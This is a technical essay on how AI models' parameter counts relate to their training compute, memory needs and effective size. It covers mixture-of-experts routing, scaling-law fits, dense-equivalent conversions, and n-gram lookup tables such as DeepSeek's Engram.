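The copying step in Alibaba's method multiplies the model's layer weights by 48. Every layer still does exactly what it did before, so the model's loss is the same on any text. Lin and colleagues point out that the large model is equivalent to the small one until training continues.

Before training begins, a program fills a network's weight matrices with small random numbers. These normally come from a generator whose whole output follows from one starting number, called the seed, so anyone with the same code and seed can reproduce the weights. Making the network a thousand times larger means changing only the few digits in the code that set its width and number of layers. The code and seed needed to regenerate all 240 terabytes of an untrained 120-trillion-parameter model could therefore fit in a short email.

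An untrained network predicts text no better than chance, whether it has a million parameters or a hundred trillion. It gives every token in the vocabulary roughly the same probability, which for GPT-3's 50,257 tokens means a loss of about ln 50,257, or 10.8. By comparison, the corrected scaling law predicts a loss of just under 2 for Chinchilla.

Rebuilding a trained network from its recipe takes far more computation than rebuilding an untrained one. The trained network's recipe is the code, the seed and the training text, if the training run can be repeated exactly. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-3's, a token takes 2 bytes to store, the same as a weight, so this recipe is shorter than the weights for any model with clearly fewer training tokens than parameters, such as Megatron-Turing NLG. Having a description shorter than its weights therefore can't by itself be what makes the untrained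 network worthless. A computer can rebuild the untrained weights by generating each number once, but to rebuild the trained ones from their recipe it has to repeat all 6*ND* operations of the training run. This difference shows up in the training compute but not in the parameter count, which is the same for both networks.

A developer could also build the 120-trillion-parameter model and train it until the money runs out. With 10²⁵ FLOP, it could train on about 14 billion tokens, and the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.23. A model with 4.6 billion parameters could reach the same loss on 93 billion tokens, using less than a three-thousandth of the compute. Using the full 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model with 290 billion parameters would lower the predicted loss to 1.91. These figures extrapolate far beyond the models used to fit the formula, so the exact losses mean little, but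 the gap is very large.

### Where memory is the tighter limit

The argument so far depends on the assumptions that every token uses every parameter and that memory is cheap. The first is false for models with mixtures of experts or lookup tables, which can store many parameters that most tokens don't use. The second holds for training, but much less well for running a finished model.

Slow, cheap storage is good enough for training because the machine reuses each weight it fetches for every token in a large batch. But a model answering a single user produces one token at a time, and it has to read all its weights again for each one. GPT-3's weights, for example, take up 350 gigabytes, enough to fill eleven V100 processors. Based on the hardware figures that Rajbhandari and colleagues give, each processor needs about 36 milliseconds to read its 32 gigabytes of weights and about half a millisecond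 to do the arithmetic, so it spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

Serving many users at once helps, because each reading of the weights then produces a token for every user. With around 80 requests in a batch, reading the weights would take about as long as doing the arithmetic. Moving the weights to cheaper solid-state drives would be too slow, because the same processors, fetching 1.6 gigabytes per second each, would take about 20 seconds per token.

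A model with 120 trillion parameters would need 7,500 V100s to hold its weights at 2 bytes each. The arithmetic for one token would occupy a single V100 for about three and a half seconds. Parameter count therefore matters to anyone planning to serve a dense model, because it determines how much fast memory they have to buy.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a special task, has a similar problem. Hall and colleagues note that it needs room for all the parameters but far less compute than the original training. *ZeRO-Infinity* estimates that the standard method needed more than 128 V100s to fit GPT-3 for fine-tuning, though 16 had enough computing power to do it in a reasonable time. This was one of the main reasons for developing the ZeRO-Infinity system, and its drives are much more useful for fine-tuning than for setting a record for model size. A single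 machine with 16 processors can hold a trillion-parameter model while fine-tuning it. Training the same model from scratch at 20 tokens per parameter would take that machine about 6,000 years, even if each processor sustained 40 trillion operations per second.

One of Alibaba's smaller tests is good evidence that parameters still matter. Lin and colleagues trained two models with the same 36-layer design for the same length of time on 48 V100s. One shared a single set of weights across all its layers and had 90 million parameters, while the other had separate weights for each layer and 1.4 billion parameters. Both did the same arithmetic for each token, but the small one ran faster because it needed less memory. It completed about 25,000 steps to the large one's 4,700, so it received about five times as much training compute.

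The small model still did much worse. Its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on a set of Wikipedia articles was 56.8, against 26.8 for the large one. Ranking the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order, while ranking them by parameters would have been correct. Alibaba's ordinary 350-million-parameter model, which was not part of the timed comparison, scored 16.6, better than both.

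## Mixtures of experts

In Alibaba's test, giving every layer its own weights added parameters but no arithmetic per token, and the model did much better. A mixture of experts applies the same idea on a larger scale. It stores many alternative sets of weights for a layer and uses only a few of them for each token, so its total parameter count can be twenty or more times its active parameter count. Anyone ranking such a model by size has to choose between the two counts.

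### How routing works

In a dense transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward part in each layer. A mixture of experts has many feed-forward networks in that place, called experts, each with its own weights. Attention stays dense. In each such layer, a token goes through four steps:

1. The router, a small matrix with one row of *d* weights for each expert, multiplies the token's list of *d* numbers. This gives one score per expert.
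2. The program keeps the *K* highest scores and skips all the other experts.
3. Each of the *K* chosen experts processes the list, just as an ordinary feed-forward part would.
4. The program divides each kept score by the sum of the kept scores, multiplies each expert's output by the resulting share, and adds the outputs together.

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, write the result as

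$$y(x) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}_K(x)} \pi_i(x)\, f_i(x)$$

where *x* is the token's list, *f*ᵢ is expert number *i*, π*ᵢ* is its share, and the sum runs over the chosen experts only. Suppose there are four experts with scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and *K* is 2. Experts 1 and 3 run, and the output is 0.6 times the first result plus 0.4 times the other. Experts 2 and 4 do no work for this token, though they may run for the next one.

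Training adjusts the router along with the rest of the model. A token changes the weights only of the experts that processed it, so an expert that gets few tokens early on may stay poor, and the router may keep choosing others. To prevent this, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, added a small penalty to the loss when experts received uneven numbers of tokens. Sarkar and colleagues instead add a correction to each expert's score and, after every training step, raise it for experts that received too few tokens. The correction affects which experts run but not their shares in the sum.

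Designs differ in the number and size of their experts. Ludziejewski and colleagues gave each token one full-sized expert out of at most 32. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, used 8 out of 288 smaller ones. Many models also have shared experts, which process every token. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that models with shared experts did clearly better than models without them. Its formula includes the proportion of shared experts along with total parameters, active parameters, data and the fineness of the experts.

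### Compute follows active parameters, memory follows the total

An expert that a token skips takes part in neither the forward pass nor the backward pass. Each active parameter still costs 6 FLOP per token, so training compute is

$$C \approx 6 N_a D$$

The machine still has to keep all *N* parameters in memory, both during training and afterwards, because the next token may be routed to any of the experts.

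Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, describe a convenient example. Their team at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained a model named Ling-mini-beta and an ordinary dense model on the same trillion tokens. The last row of the table adds a hypothetical dense model with the same total size as Ling-mini-beta:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory when finished | Memory in training | Training compute (FLOP) |
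|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-mini-beta | 17.5 billion | 0.85 billion | 35 gigabytes | 280 gigabytes | 5.1 × 10²¹ |
| Dense model | 6.1 billion | 6.1 billion | 12 gigabytes | 98 gigabytes | 3.7 × 10²² |
| Dense, same total size | 17.5 billion | 17.5 billion | 35 gigabytes | 280 gigabytes | 1.1 × 10²³ |

Ling-mini-beta needs as much memory as the hypothetical model and about a twentieth of its compute. In a mixture of experts, the squared relation between size and training compute applies to the active parameters. If Cerebras's 120-trillion-parameter machine held a mixture of experts with a twentieth of its parameters active, training it on 20 tokens per active parameter would take about 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 1.7 × 10³⁰. That is 400 times less, but still 430 times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

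Studies disagree about the accuracy of 6*N*ₐ*D*. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a fuller count for models with a context of 2,048 tokens and found a ratio close to 1 at every level of sparsity. Wan and colleagues say it is systematically too low. The designs they tested, with a context of 8,192 tokens, needed between 7 and 17 FLOP per active parameter for each token instead of 6. At the upper end, the formula leaves out almost two thirds of the arithmetic. The shortfall comes from the part of attention that compares tokens with each other, which is a larger share of the work when few parameters are active.

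When a finished model serves one user, it reads only the active weights for each token, which is fast. When it serves many users at once, their tokens go to different experts. If 100 tokens each went to 8 of 288 experts at random, about 94 percent of the experts would have at least one token to process, and the machine would have to read nearly all the weights.

### "Much weaker" parameters

In 2021, Pablo Villalobos and Jaime Sevilla published an early version of their dataset of parameter counts, with just over a hundred entries, and asked for help with it. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who follows research on scaling, replied that they should also record the kind of parameter. GShard and the Switch Transformer, two mixtures of experts from Google, stood out from the rest of the graph. Branwen said this was because such models, and large embedding tables, use "much weaker" parameters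 than dense models like GPT-3. He recommended plotting models by FLOP, or perhaps by training FLOP per parameter.

The compilers asked how the parameters were weaker, and whether lower numerical precision was the reason. Branwen said the reason was routing. A model might store 1.3 trillion parameters but use only about 20 billion of them, he guessed, for a given input, whereas GPT-3 uses nearly all of its 175 billion every time. More speculatively, he added that separate experts might encourage redundancy and memorization at the expense of deeper abstractions.

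Branwen's ratio is easy to work out. For any of these models, training compute per stored parameter is

$$\frac{C}{N} \approx 6D \times \frac{N_a}{N}$$

Training a dense model on a trillion tokens takes 6 trillion FLOP per parameter. Ling-mini-beta, a mixture-of-experts model trained on the same number of tokens, took 0.29 trillion. It uses about 3 percent of its experts for each token, so the average expert was trained on only around 30 billion tokens. A parameter in such an expert received far less training than one in the dense model, and it contributes to far fewer predictions.

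Google had released the Switch Transformer in two very large versions, and they support Branwen up to a point. The researchers compared them with T5-XXL, a dense Google model. The loss here measures how well each model filled in missing stretches of text after 500,000 training steps:

| Model | Total parameters | Arithmetic per token, relative to T5-XXL | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL (dense) | 11 billion | 1 | 1.095 |
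| Switch-C | 1,571 billion | about 1/7 | 1.043 |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 1 | 1.008 |

Switch-XXL beat Switch-C with a quarter of the parameters because it did about seven times as much arithmetic on each token. It also scored higher on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, by 89.6 to 87.7. A ranking by total parameters would wrongly put Switch-C ahead of Switch-XXL. But a ranking by compute puts Switch-C below T5-XXL, even though Switch-C had the lower loss. So the parameters that are idle on most tokens each contributed little, but a trillion and a half of them made up for Switch-C doing far less arithmetic than T5-XXL.

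### What the idle parameters contribute

Abnar and colleagues at Apple measured the two effects separately. They trained models with compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP and varied the sparsity *S*, the share of experts inactive for each token, from 0 in a dense model to 98 percent.

At every compute budget, the best model had a lower loss when sparsity was higher. It had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so it used less arithmetic per token and could train on more text. Tian and colleagues found the same shift. By their formulas, the best mixture of experts at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP uses about 37 percent less arithmetic per token than the best dense model and trains on 1.6 times as much text.

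At any given sparsity, extra parameters helped only up to a best total size, because a larger model could not train on enough tokens within the compute budget. When Abnar and colleagues fixed the total size instead, there was usually a best sparsity, which was higher for larger models. At most budgets, models with up to about 500 million parameters did best when they were dense. For a given size, a bigger budget favored lower sparsity. (The paper's closing discussion reverses this trend, but its graphs and appendix both show it.) A small model with plenty of compute can already train on a lot of text, so it gains little from doing less arithmetic per token.

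They summarized the results in an extended version of the Chinchilla law:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{P}{(1-S)^{\lambda}} + \frac{Q}{N^{\gamma}(1-S)^{\delta}}$$

The first three terms are familiar, except that *N* is now the total parameter count. *P* and *Q* are two more fitted constants. The fitted exponent λ is negative (−0.17), so the term with *P* shrinks as sparsity rises, while the term with *Q* grows. The exponents in the *Q* term, δ and γ, are both 0.16, and (1 − *S*)*N* is roughly the number of active parameters, *N*ₐ, so the term is roughly 17.26/*N*ₐ^0.16. It represents the loss added by doing little arithmetic per token.

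With the published constants, the formula predicts the effect of adding 9 billion parameters to a dense model with 1 billion, all in experts that any one token skips. The resulting model has 10 billion parameters and a sparsity of 90 percent. Its predicted loss on the same text is 0.20 lower than the original model's, while the training compute hardly changes. Making all 10 billion parameters active would lower the loss by 0.25 from the original but multiply the compute by ten. By this estimate, the sparse model gets about four fifths of the benefit of a fully dense model with a tenth of the compute.

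That figure depends on the formula's accuracy. The formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the data used to fit it, but 68 percent in the held-out models, which had 98 percent sparsity. The separate terms are also somewhat uncertain. Sarkar and colleagues, at Amazon, fitted the same formula to their own runs and predicted the loss of their largest models to within half a percent, but the constants changed substantially with the size of the experts. In their final version, which includes expert size, λ is positive. They warn that their data determine most of the constants only in combination, so different sets of constants can fit about equally well and assign the gain to different terms.

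Reading comprehension was an exception to the rule that sparser is better. On most tests, two models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their sparsity, but on reading comprehension the sparser model tended to do slightly worse. Abnar and colleagues suggest that this is because it does less computation on each token when it answers. To see whether writing more tokens could compensate, they took existing models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 series and used examples of different lengths to make them write longer or shorter solutions to school mathematics problems. All the models did better with longer solutions, and the one mixture of experts gained more per extra word than would be expected of dense models with as many active parameters. That fits the explanation, but the evidence comes from a single mixture of experts on a different kind of task.

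The total parameter count matters much less in theory than in these experiments. In *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026) proves an upper limit on the error of an idealized mixture of experts. The limit depends on the active parameters as it would for a dense network, but it has an added term for the number of possible routes through the model. This term grows with *K* ln(*eM*/*K*), where *M* is the number of experts, *K* is the number used for each token, and *e* is about 2.718. Going from 288 experts to 576 while using 8 raises it by only 15 percent. But this is a worst-case limit, so a real model whose router learns useful specializations can have a considerably lower error.

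### When memory or machines are limited

The experiments at a fixed compute budget treat memory as free. Ludziejewski and colleagues asked which model is best when memory is limited too. They trained over 280 models and fitted a law that has the Chinchilla form for any given number of experts, with active parameters in the size term. Only the constants change:

$$\text{dense:}\quad L = 1.364 + \frac{30.36}{N_a^{0.182}} + \frac{53.98}{D^{0.197}}$$

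$$\text{8 experts:}\quad L = 1.364 + \frac{21.83}{N_a^{0.168}} + \frac{119.9}{D^{0.234}}$$

The main difference is in the exponent on *D*, so a model with more experts gains more from extra text. With 683 million active parameters, eight experts lower the predicted loss by 0.03 after 2 billion tokens and by 0.07 after 16 billion.

They then compared three models that all had 1.1 billion parameters in total and the same training compute. One was dense, one had two experts with 709 million parameters active, and one had four experts with 426 million active. Both mixtures of experts reached a lower loss, even when the dense model had trained past its best ratio of tokens to parameters. The gain was small. If the dense model trains on 12 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 2.619 for the dense model, 2.608 for the two-expert model and 2.601 for the four-expert model. But the four-expert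 model also needs 61 percent less compute per token to run. Total parameters and training compute are the same for all three models, so neither measure shows how they differ in splitting the budget between active parameters and text.

When memory is fixed, a large enough compute budget makes a dense model the better choice. For a single Nvidia H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, the law predicts that 16 experts are best at 10²² FLOP, 8 at 10²³ and a dense model at 10²⁴. With eight such processors, it predicts that 16 experts are still best at 10²⁴. This matches Apple's finding that more compute favors lower sparsity when the total size is fixed.

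Sarkar and colleagues also examined the limit set by hardware speed. When the budget counted only FLOPs, their fitted loss kept falling as models became sparser, up to the sparsest their data covered, in which a token skips 98.5 percent of the parameters. But processors do not perform every FLOP equally fast. Experts sit on different processors, so tokens have to travel between them, and many small experts require many small matrix multiplications, which use the hardware inefficiently. On 512 processors, the sparsest design in one comparison took 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the densest.

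They worked through a case with 32 Nvidia B200 processors available for five days. Above a sparsity of 96 percent, the processors could not finish the planned 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time. When they optimized for the processors instead of for FLOP, the best sparsity moved inside the tested range, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than at 98.5 percent. They also report that training runs of models with up to 250 billion total parameters confirmed the change in ranking.

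Stopping short of the theoretical optimum may raise loss only slightly. Across more than 670 models, Wan and colleagues found that the range of designs with nearly the best loss widened as compute increased. But their largest compute budget was 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

### Converting to a dense model's size

Since a mixture of experts has two parameter counts, people often want one number that they can compare with a dense model's. The effective parameter count is the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss. A popular shortcut is the geometric mean of the two counts:

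$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \sqrt{N \times N_a}$$

On a logarithmic scale, this is halfway between the active count and the total. The rule has no derivation, but it can be tested.

Tian and colleagues provide two cases. They cite DeepSeekMoE, a model with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters that performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. Their own Ling-mini-beta finished with a slightly lower loss than the 6.1-billion-parameter dense model trained on the same text. Further estimates come from solving the formulas of Abnar and Ludziejewski for the dense size that gives the same loss, in the latter case after 16 billion tokens:

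| Model | Total | Active | Geometric mean | Dense equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 16 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.7 billion | about 7 billion |
| Ling-mini-beta | 17.5 billion | 0.85 billion | 3.9 billion | at least 6.1 billion |
| Abnar formula, 90% sparsity | 10 billion | 1 billion | 3.2 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Ludziejewski formula, 4 experts | 3.0 billion | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 1.5 billion |
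| Ludziejewski formula, 8 experts | 3.3 billion | 0.68 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Ludziejewski formula, 32 experts | 5.0 billion | 0.32 billion | 1.3 billion | 0.9 billion |

The rule is nearly exact for DeepSeekMoE, but its estimate is more than a third too low for Ling-mini-beta and 19 to 36 percent too high for the three models in the bottom rows. It is still closer than either raw count in every row.

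One difficulty is that a model's dense equivalent changes during training. For the model with eight experts, it rises from 0.87 billion parameters after 2 billion tokens to 1.19 billion after 16 billion, while the geometric mean stays at 1.5 billion. The size of the experts also matters. Ludziejewski and colleagues used full-sized experts and expected smaller ones to do better, and Ling-mini-beta had small experts.

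Tian and colleagues offer a more careful conversion. Their "efficiency leverage" is the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the mixture of experts needs. In over 300 training runs, leverage grew as the share of active experts fell and as the compute budget rose. It also depended on the size of the experts and was highest at intermediate sizes, while shared experts mattered less. For a model that uses 3.1 percent of its experts, their formula predicts a leverage of over 7 at 10²² FLOP. When both models train on the same text, the parameter count of the equivalent dense model is roughly the leverage times the mixture's active parameters. Ling-mini-beta, with 0.85 billion active parameters, matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, which corresponds to a leverage of about 7.2.

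In the same comparison, the dense model used seven times as much training compute as Ling-mini-beta and performed slightly worse. Compute ranks models well within one design, but comparing different designs requires a correction for efficiency. Here that correction is larger than the compute gap between GPT-3 and Chinchilla.

Any conversion based on loss also averages over tasks. Sparser models did worse on reading comprehension at equal loss, so their effective size for that task would be smaller. It would probably be larger for recalling facts, because earlier research that Abnar and colleagues review found that extra experts help memorization more than reasoning. Lookup tables are the extreme case, with a huge number of parameters and almost no arithmetic.

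Wan and colleagues report FLOP per token, active parameters and total parameters separately, without any conversion. Three of their designs needed almost the same FLOP per token but ranged from 5.3 to 10 billion total parameters.

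## Lookup tables and the storage of facts

An expert in a mixture of experts does arithmetic with all its parameters whenever a token reaches it. A lookup table does almost none. Every language model has one, the embedding table, which holds about 0.62 billion of GPT-3's parameters. A token's number in the vocabulary is the address of its row, and the computer copies that row and leaves the others alone. A vocabulary ten times larger would add 5.6 billion parameters without making the lookup any more work. (Many models use the same table again at the output, where they do multiply by every row.)

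Systems that recommend products or videos use far bigger tables. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes recommendation models with hundreds of categories of input, some of which have millions or even billions of possible entries. A table with a row of 64 numbers for each of a billion products would have 64 billion parameters, over a third of GPT-3's count, but the model would use only 64 of them for each product it considered.

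*N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) explains that the model reads a fixed number of rows for each token, regardless of the table's size, and computes their addresses from the input without searching the table. A developer can therefore add almost any number of parameters to a table and hardly change the training compute.

### How Engram works

Cheng, Tian and their co-authors, from DeepSeek and Peking University, presented a table for language models called Engram in January 2026. Its rows belong to short sequences of tokens, known as n-grams, instead of single tokens. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion different pairs and 2 quadrillion triples, so no table could have a row for each. Engram uses hashing, which means that a fixed arithmetic rule converts each sequence into a row number and many sequences share a row. At each position in the text, the steps are:

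1. The program treats tokens that differ only in form, such as "Apple" and "apple" with a space before it, as the same token. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23 percent.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three, and puts each sequence through eight different hash functions. Every function gives a row number in its own table.
3. It fetches the 16 rows and joins them into one list.
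4. Two matrices convert this list into a key and a value. The key determines how much of the value to use.
5. The program multiplies the value by that amount, mixes in a little from neighboring positions, and adds the result to the token's own list of numbers.

Using eight functions helps because two unrelated phrases may share a row in one table but are unlikely to share a row in all eight. The fourth step, called gating, brings in the context. If *h* is the token's current list, *k* is the key (both rescaled to a standard size) and *d* is their length, the gate is

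$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The rows depend only on the last three tokens, but *h* already contains information from earlier in the text. When the two don't fit together, the gate moves toward 0 and the rows have little effect. In a trained model, Cheng and colleagues saw the gate open widest at the end of fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way".

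Engram computes its row numbers from the text alone, whereas a router needs the output of earlier layers to pick an expert. The machine can therefore start fetching rows from slower, cheaper memory while the first layers are still running. The team tested this with a table of 100 billion parameters, which takes 200 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, and kept all of it in ordinary computer memory instead of on the processor. Adding the table to a dense model with 4 billion parameters raised its total to 104 billion and slowed it from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens per second, or by 1.9 percent. A dense model with 8 billion parameters slowed by 2.8 percent. The test measured only speed, which doesn't depend on the values stored in the table.

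### Tables against experts

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a parameter is more useful in a table or in an expert by moving inactive parameters from experts into the table while keeping total parameters, active parameters and training compute fixed. They ran this comparison at two scales, with 5.7 billion total parameters at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and with 9.9 billion at 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. About a tenth of the parameters were active in both cases.

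The best models had 20 to 25 percent of their inactive parameters in the table. At the larger budget, the loss fell from 1.7248 with no table to 1.7109 near the best split. A model with about 60 percent in the table did only as well as one with no table, and moving more parameters out of the experts made it worse.

The team then trained four larger models on the same 262 billion tokens. All four had 3.8 billion active parameters, so each took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and TriviaQA asks trivia questions:

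| Model | Total parameters | In the table | Loss | MMLU | BBH | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense-4B | 4.1 billion | none | 1.768 | 48.6 | 42.8 | 33.0 |
| MoE-27B | 26.7 billion | none | 1.634 | 57.4 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Engram-27B | 26.7 billion | 5.7 billion | 1.622 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 50.7 |
| Engram-40B | 39.5 billion | 18.5 billion | 1.610 | 60.6 | 57.5 | 51.8 |

Most of the improvement over the dense model came from the experts, and the table added a little more. Engram-27B reached MoE-27B's final loss after 46,000 of its 50,000 training steps, so the table saved about 8 percent of the compute. The benchmark gains look more impressive, especially the five points on BBH. Engram-40B has 12.8 billion more parameters than Engram-27B, all in the table, but its scores are only slightly higher on most tests and lower on a few. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to too little training,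 since the larger model's advantage in loss was still growing when training ended.

Another experiment measured how much a larger table helps when nothing else changes. Each model was a mixture of experts with 3 billion parameters plus a table of between 258,000 and 10 million slots, trained on 100 billion tokens. The largest table added about 13 billion parameters. As the table grew, the loss fell along a power law, with no sign of leveling off in the range tested. In a related test with the same size of model, a table of 1.6 billion parameters lowered the loss from 1.808 to 1.768. Training compute would reflect almost none of this improvement, because the extra parameters need almost no arithmetic.

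In the same month, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, made a similar comparison in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*. They trained pairs of models with the same total parameters on 300 billion tokens. One model in each pair got its extra parameters as experts and the other got them as an n-gram table. Despite the paper's title, adding experts worked better when the model had few of them. The table worked better once the model had many experts, because each additional expert helped less, but only until the table took up about half of all the model's parameters.

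The two studies agree more closely than their headline figures do. Meituan's 50 percent is the share at which a table stops being worthwhile, not the best share. DeepSeek's equivalent is 60 percent of the inactive parameters, or 54 percent of the total.

Liu and colleagues also found that wider models could benefit from larger tables. With 280 million active parameters, the table performed worse than experts once total parameters exceeded 30 times the active count, but with 1.3 billion, it still performed clearly better at 50 times. In their first attempts, the table's output had little effect because the output of the first attention layer was about ten times as large. Scaling up the table's output lowered the loss by 0.02, a larger improvement than DeepSeek got by moving parameters from experts into a table. Comparisons of tables and experts can therefore depend on details that neither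 parameter count nor compute reflects.

Both companies later released models with large tables. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Lite has 68.5 billion parameters, over 30 billion of them in embeddings, and uses 2.9 to 4.5 billion per token. DeepSeek's September 2026 model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), has 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion elsewhere. It uses 8 billion per token when processing a prompt and 16 billion when generating text. The tables hold about 27 percent of its inactive parameters, slightly more than the share that worked best in the small experiments.

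### How much of a dense model a table replaces

Comparing a model that has a lookup table with a dense model requires a conversion, as with mixtures of experts. Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, measured one for Chorus, a design that feeds shared n-gram tables into the input and into attention. He trained models of 16 to 349 million parameters, each size with and without tables, on 1.34 billion tokens of Polish printed before 1918. He then worked out how large a model without tables would need to be to match the loss of a model with them.

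When the tables had about as many parameters as the rest of the model, a 16-million-parameter model matched a plain model 1.34 times its size. That ratio fell to 1.29 at 47 million parameters and 1.16 at 349 million. Each parameter in the added module therefore replaced 0.31 ordinary parameters in the smallest model and 0.14 in the largest.

Bigger tables helped, but less and less. These are the results for the 47-million-parameter model. The last column is the average number of times training read each n-gram row, worked out from the sizes that Kocur gives:

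| Total parameters | Plain model with the same loss | Mean reads per row |
|---|---|---|
| 98 million | 61 million | 18,000 |
| 252 million | 70 million | 3,900 |
| 1,069 million | 81 million | 760 |

The model in the last row has over a billion parameters but a higher loss than a plain model with 107 million. Its total parameter count overstates its effective size by a factor of 13. Training compute understates it, but by much less. The model needed about 7 percent more arithmetic per token than a plain 47-million-parameter model, and a plain model with the same loss would have needed about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token as this one.

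Much of the apparent benefit of tables can come from poor tuning. When Kocur used one untuned learning rate (the size of the training steps) for both kinds of model, the 47-million-parameter model with equal-size tables seemed to match a plain model 1.47 times its size. Tuning the rate separately for each kind reduced this multiplier to 1.29. A lower learning rate for the tables raised the multipliers by 0.02 to 0.07, but they still fell as models grew.

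Kocur's falling multipliers may not conflict with Meituan's finding that wider models benefit more, because his larger models were also deeper, and Liu and colleagues report that tables help deep models less. Meituan also compared tables with extra experts, while Kocur compared them with a larger dense model. His models are tiny by current standards, and the largest was trained on fewer than four tokens per parameter, so the exact multipliers may not hold for large models trained on modern text.

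### How often training reads each row

A dense model uses each parameter on every training token. A row in a table takes part only when the text contains one of its sequences. If each token reads one of *M* rows and the model trains on *D* tokens, the mean number of reads per row is

$$\frac{D}{M}$$

DeepSeek's largest test table had 10 million slots, and the model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so each slot was read 10,000 times on average. The model used each ordinary parameter in its attention layers on all 100 billion tokens.

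Most rows get far fewer reads than the mean, because a few sequences make up much of any text. By Zipf's law, which n-grams roughly follow, the sequence at rank *r* occurs about 1/*r* as often as the commonest one. If every sequence had its own row, the row at rank *r* would get about

$$\frac{D}{r\,(\ln M + 0.58)}$$

reads. With DeepSeek's figures, the commonest sequence would take 6 billion of the 100 billion reads. The row in the middle of the ranking would get about 1,200 and the last row about 600, and only 6 percent of rows would reach the mean. If the table had a billion rows and the text stayed the same, the mean would fall to 100 and the last row would get about 5 reads. Hashing evens this out a little because several sequences share each row, but then one row has to serve sequences that have nothing to do with each other.

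Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond N-gram* that the share of rows that had received enough updates fell sharply as the table grew, and that most of what the table had learned was in the rows of frequent tokens. Most rows in a large table stay close to their starting values, so they add to the parameter count but hold little learned information. An untrained network, which anyone can generate from a seed, is the extreme case of this.

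Adding more tables side by side doesn't solve the problem. Tables that receive the same tokens also receive similar gradients, and Chen and colleagues found that the tables' rows ended up nearly parallel. Their design gives each frequent token its own row and has rare tokens share rows. At 0.73 billion parameters, it averaged 48.5 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 47.2 percent for Engram, and used a much smaller table.

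A badly chosen hash function can also waste rows. Liu and colleagues noticed that collisions between pairs of tokens jumped whenever the number of rows was close to a multiple of the vocabulary size. For example, if the table has exactly 30 times as many rows as the vocabulary has tokens, their hash function gives each token 30 rows, whatever comes before it. A common word may follow thousands of different words, and all those pairs have to share its 30 rows, while the 30 rows of a rare word stay almost empty.

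Another approach is to fill the table without training it. Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Grafting*, ran a finished model over the most frequent n-grams and stored its internal representations as fixed rows. They did this because training Engram became less efficient once the table held more than 70 percent of the parameters. With 2.8 billion trainable parameters, a model using these fixed rows averaged 53.9 on benchmarks, compared with 52.4 for ordinary Engram and 52.0 for a plain mixture of experts. Two such tables hold about 12 billion numbers, over four times the model's trainable parameter count. It is debatable whether to count these numbers as the model's parameters, and most of the compute that produced them went into training another model.

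Frequent reads don't guarantee a useful table either. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on two models called Metis-1.6, describes n-gram tables with about 1.73 million rows each. Training read each row about 465,000 times on average, but it also pushed the gates nearly shut in both models, and the tables never changed the token's list of numbers by more than 0.85 percent. Removing the tables made almost no difference, though in one of the models they held about 1.8 billion parameters (16 tables with 64 numbers per row). The report suggests that earlier layers were already combining neighboring tokens, and that collisions had filled the rows with noise.

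### Whether the table holds the facts

To test whether an Engram model's lookup table stores facts, Cheng and colleagues switched the table off after training. The model kept 29 to 44 percent of its score on tests of factual knowledge, but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. They concluded that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

That conclusion goes further than the test allows. The rest of the model had always trained with the table in place, so removing it causes damage unrelated to where facts are stored. The paper acknowledges this mismatch. Kocur ran a similar test with a quiz about facts from the period of his Polish texts. At 349 million parameters, the model with tables answered 24.0 percent of the questions correctly and the plain model 23.3 percent, which is a tie. Setting the n-gram tables to zero cut the first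 model's score to 6.7 percent, even though the tables had not helped it know any more than the plain model. The test shows that a model relies on its table, but a model trained without one might have stored the same facts elsewhere.

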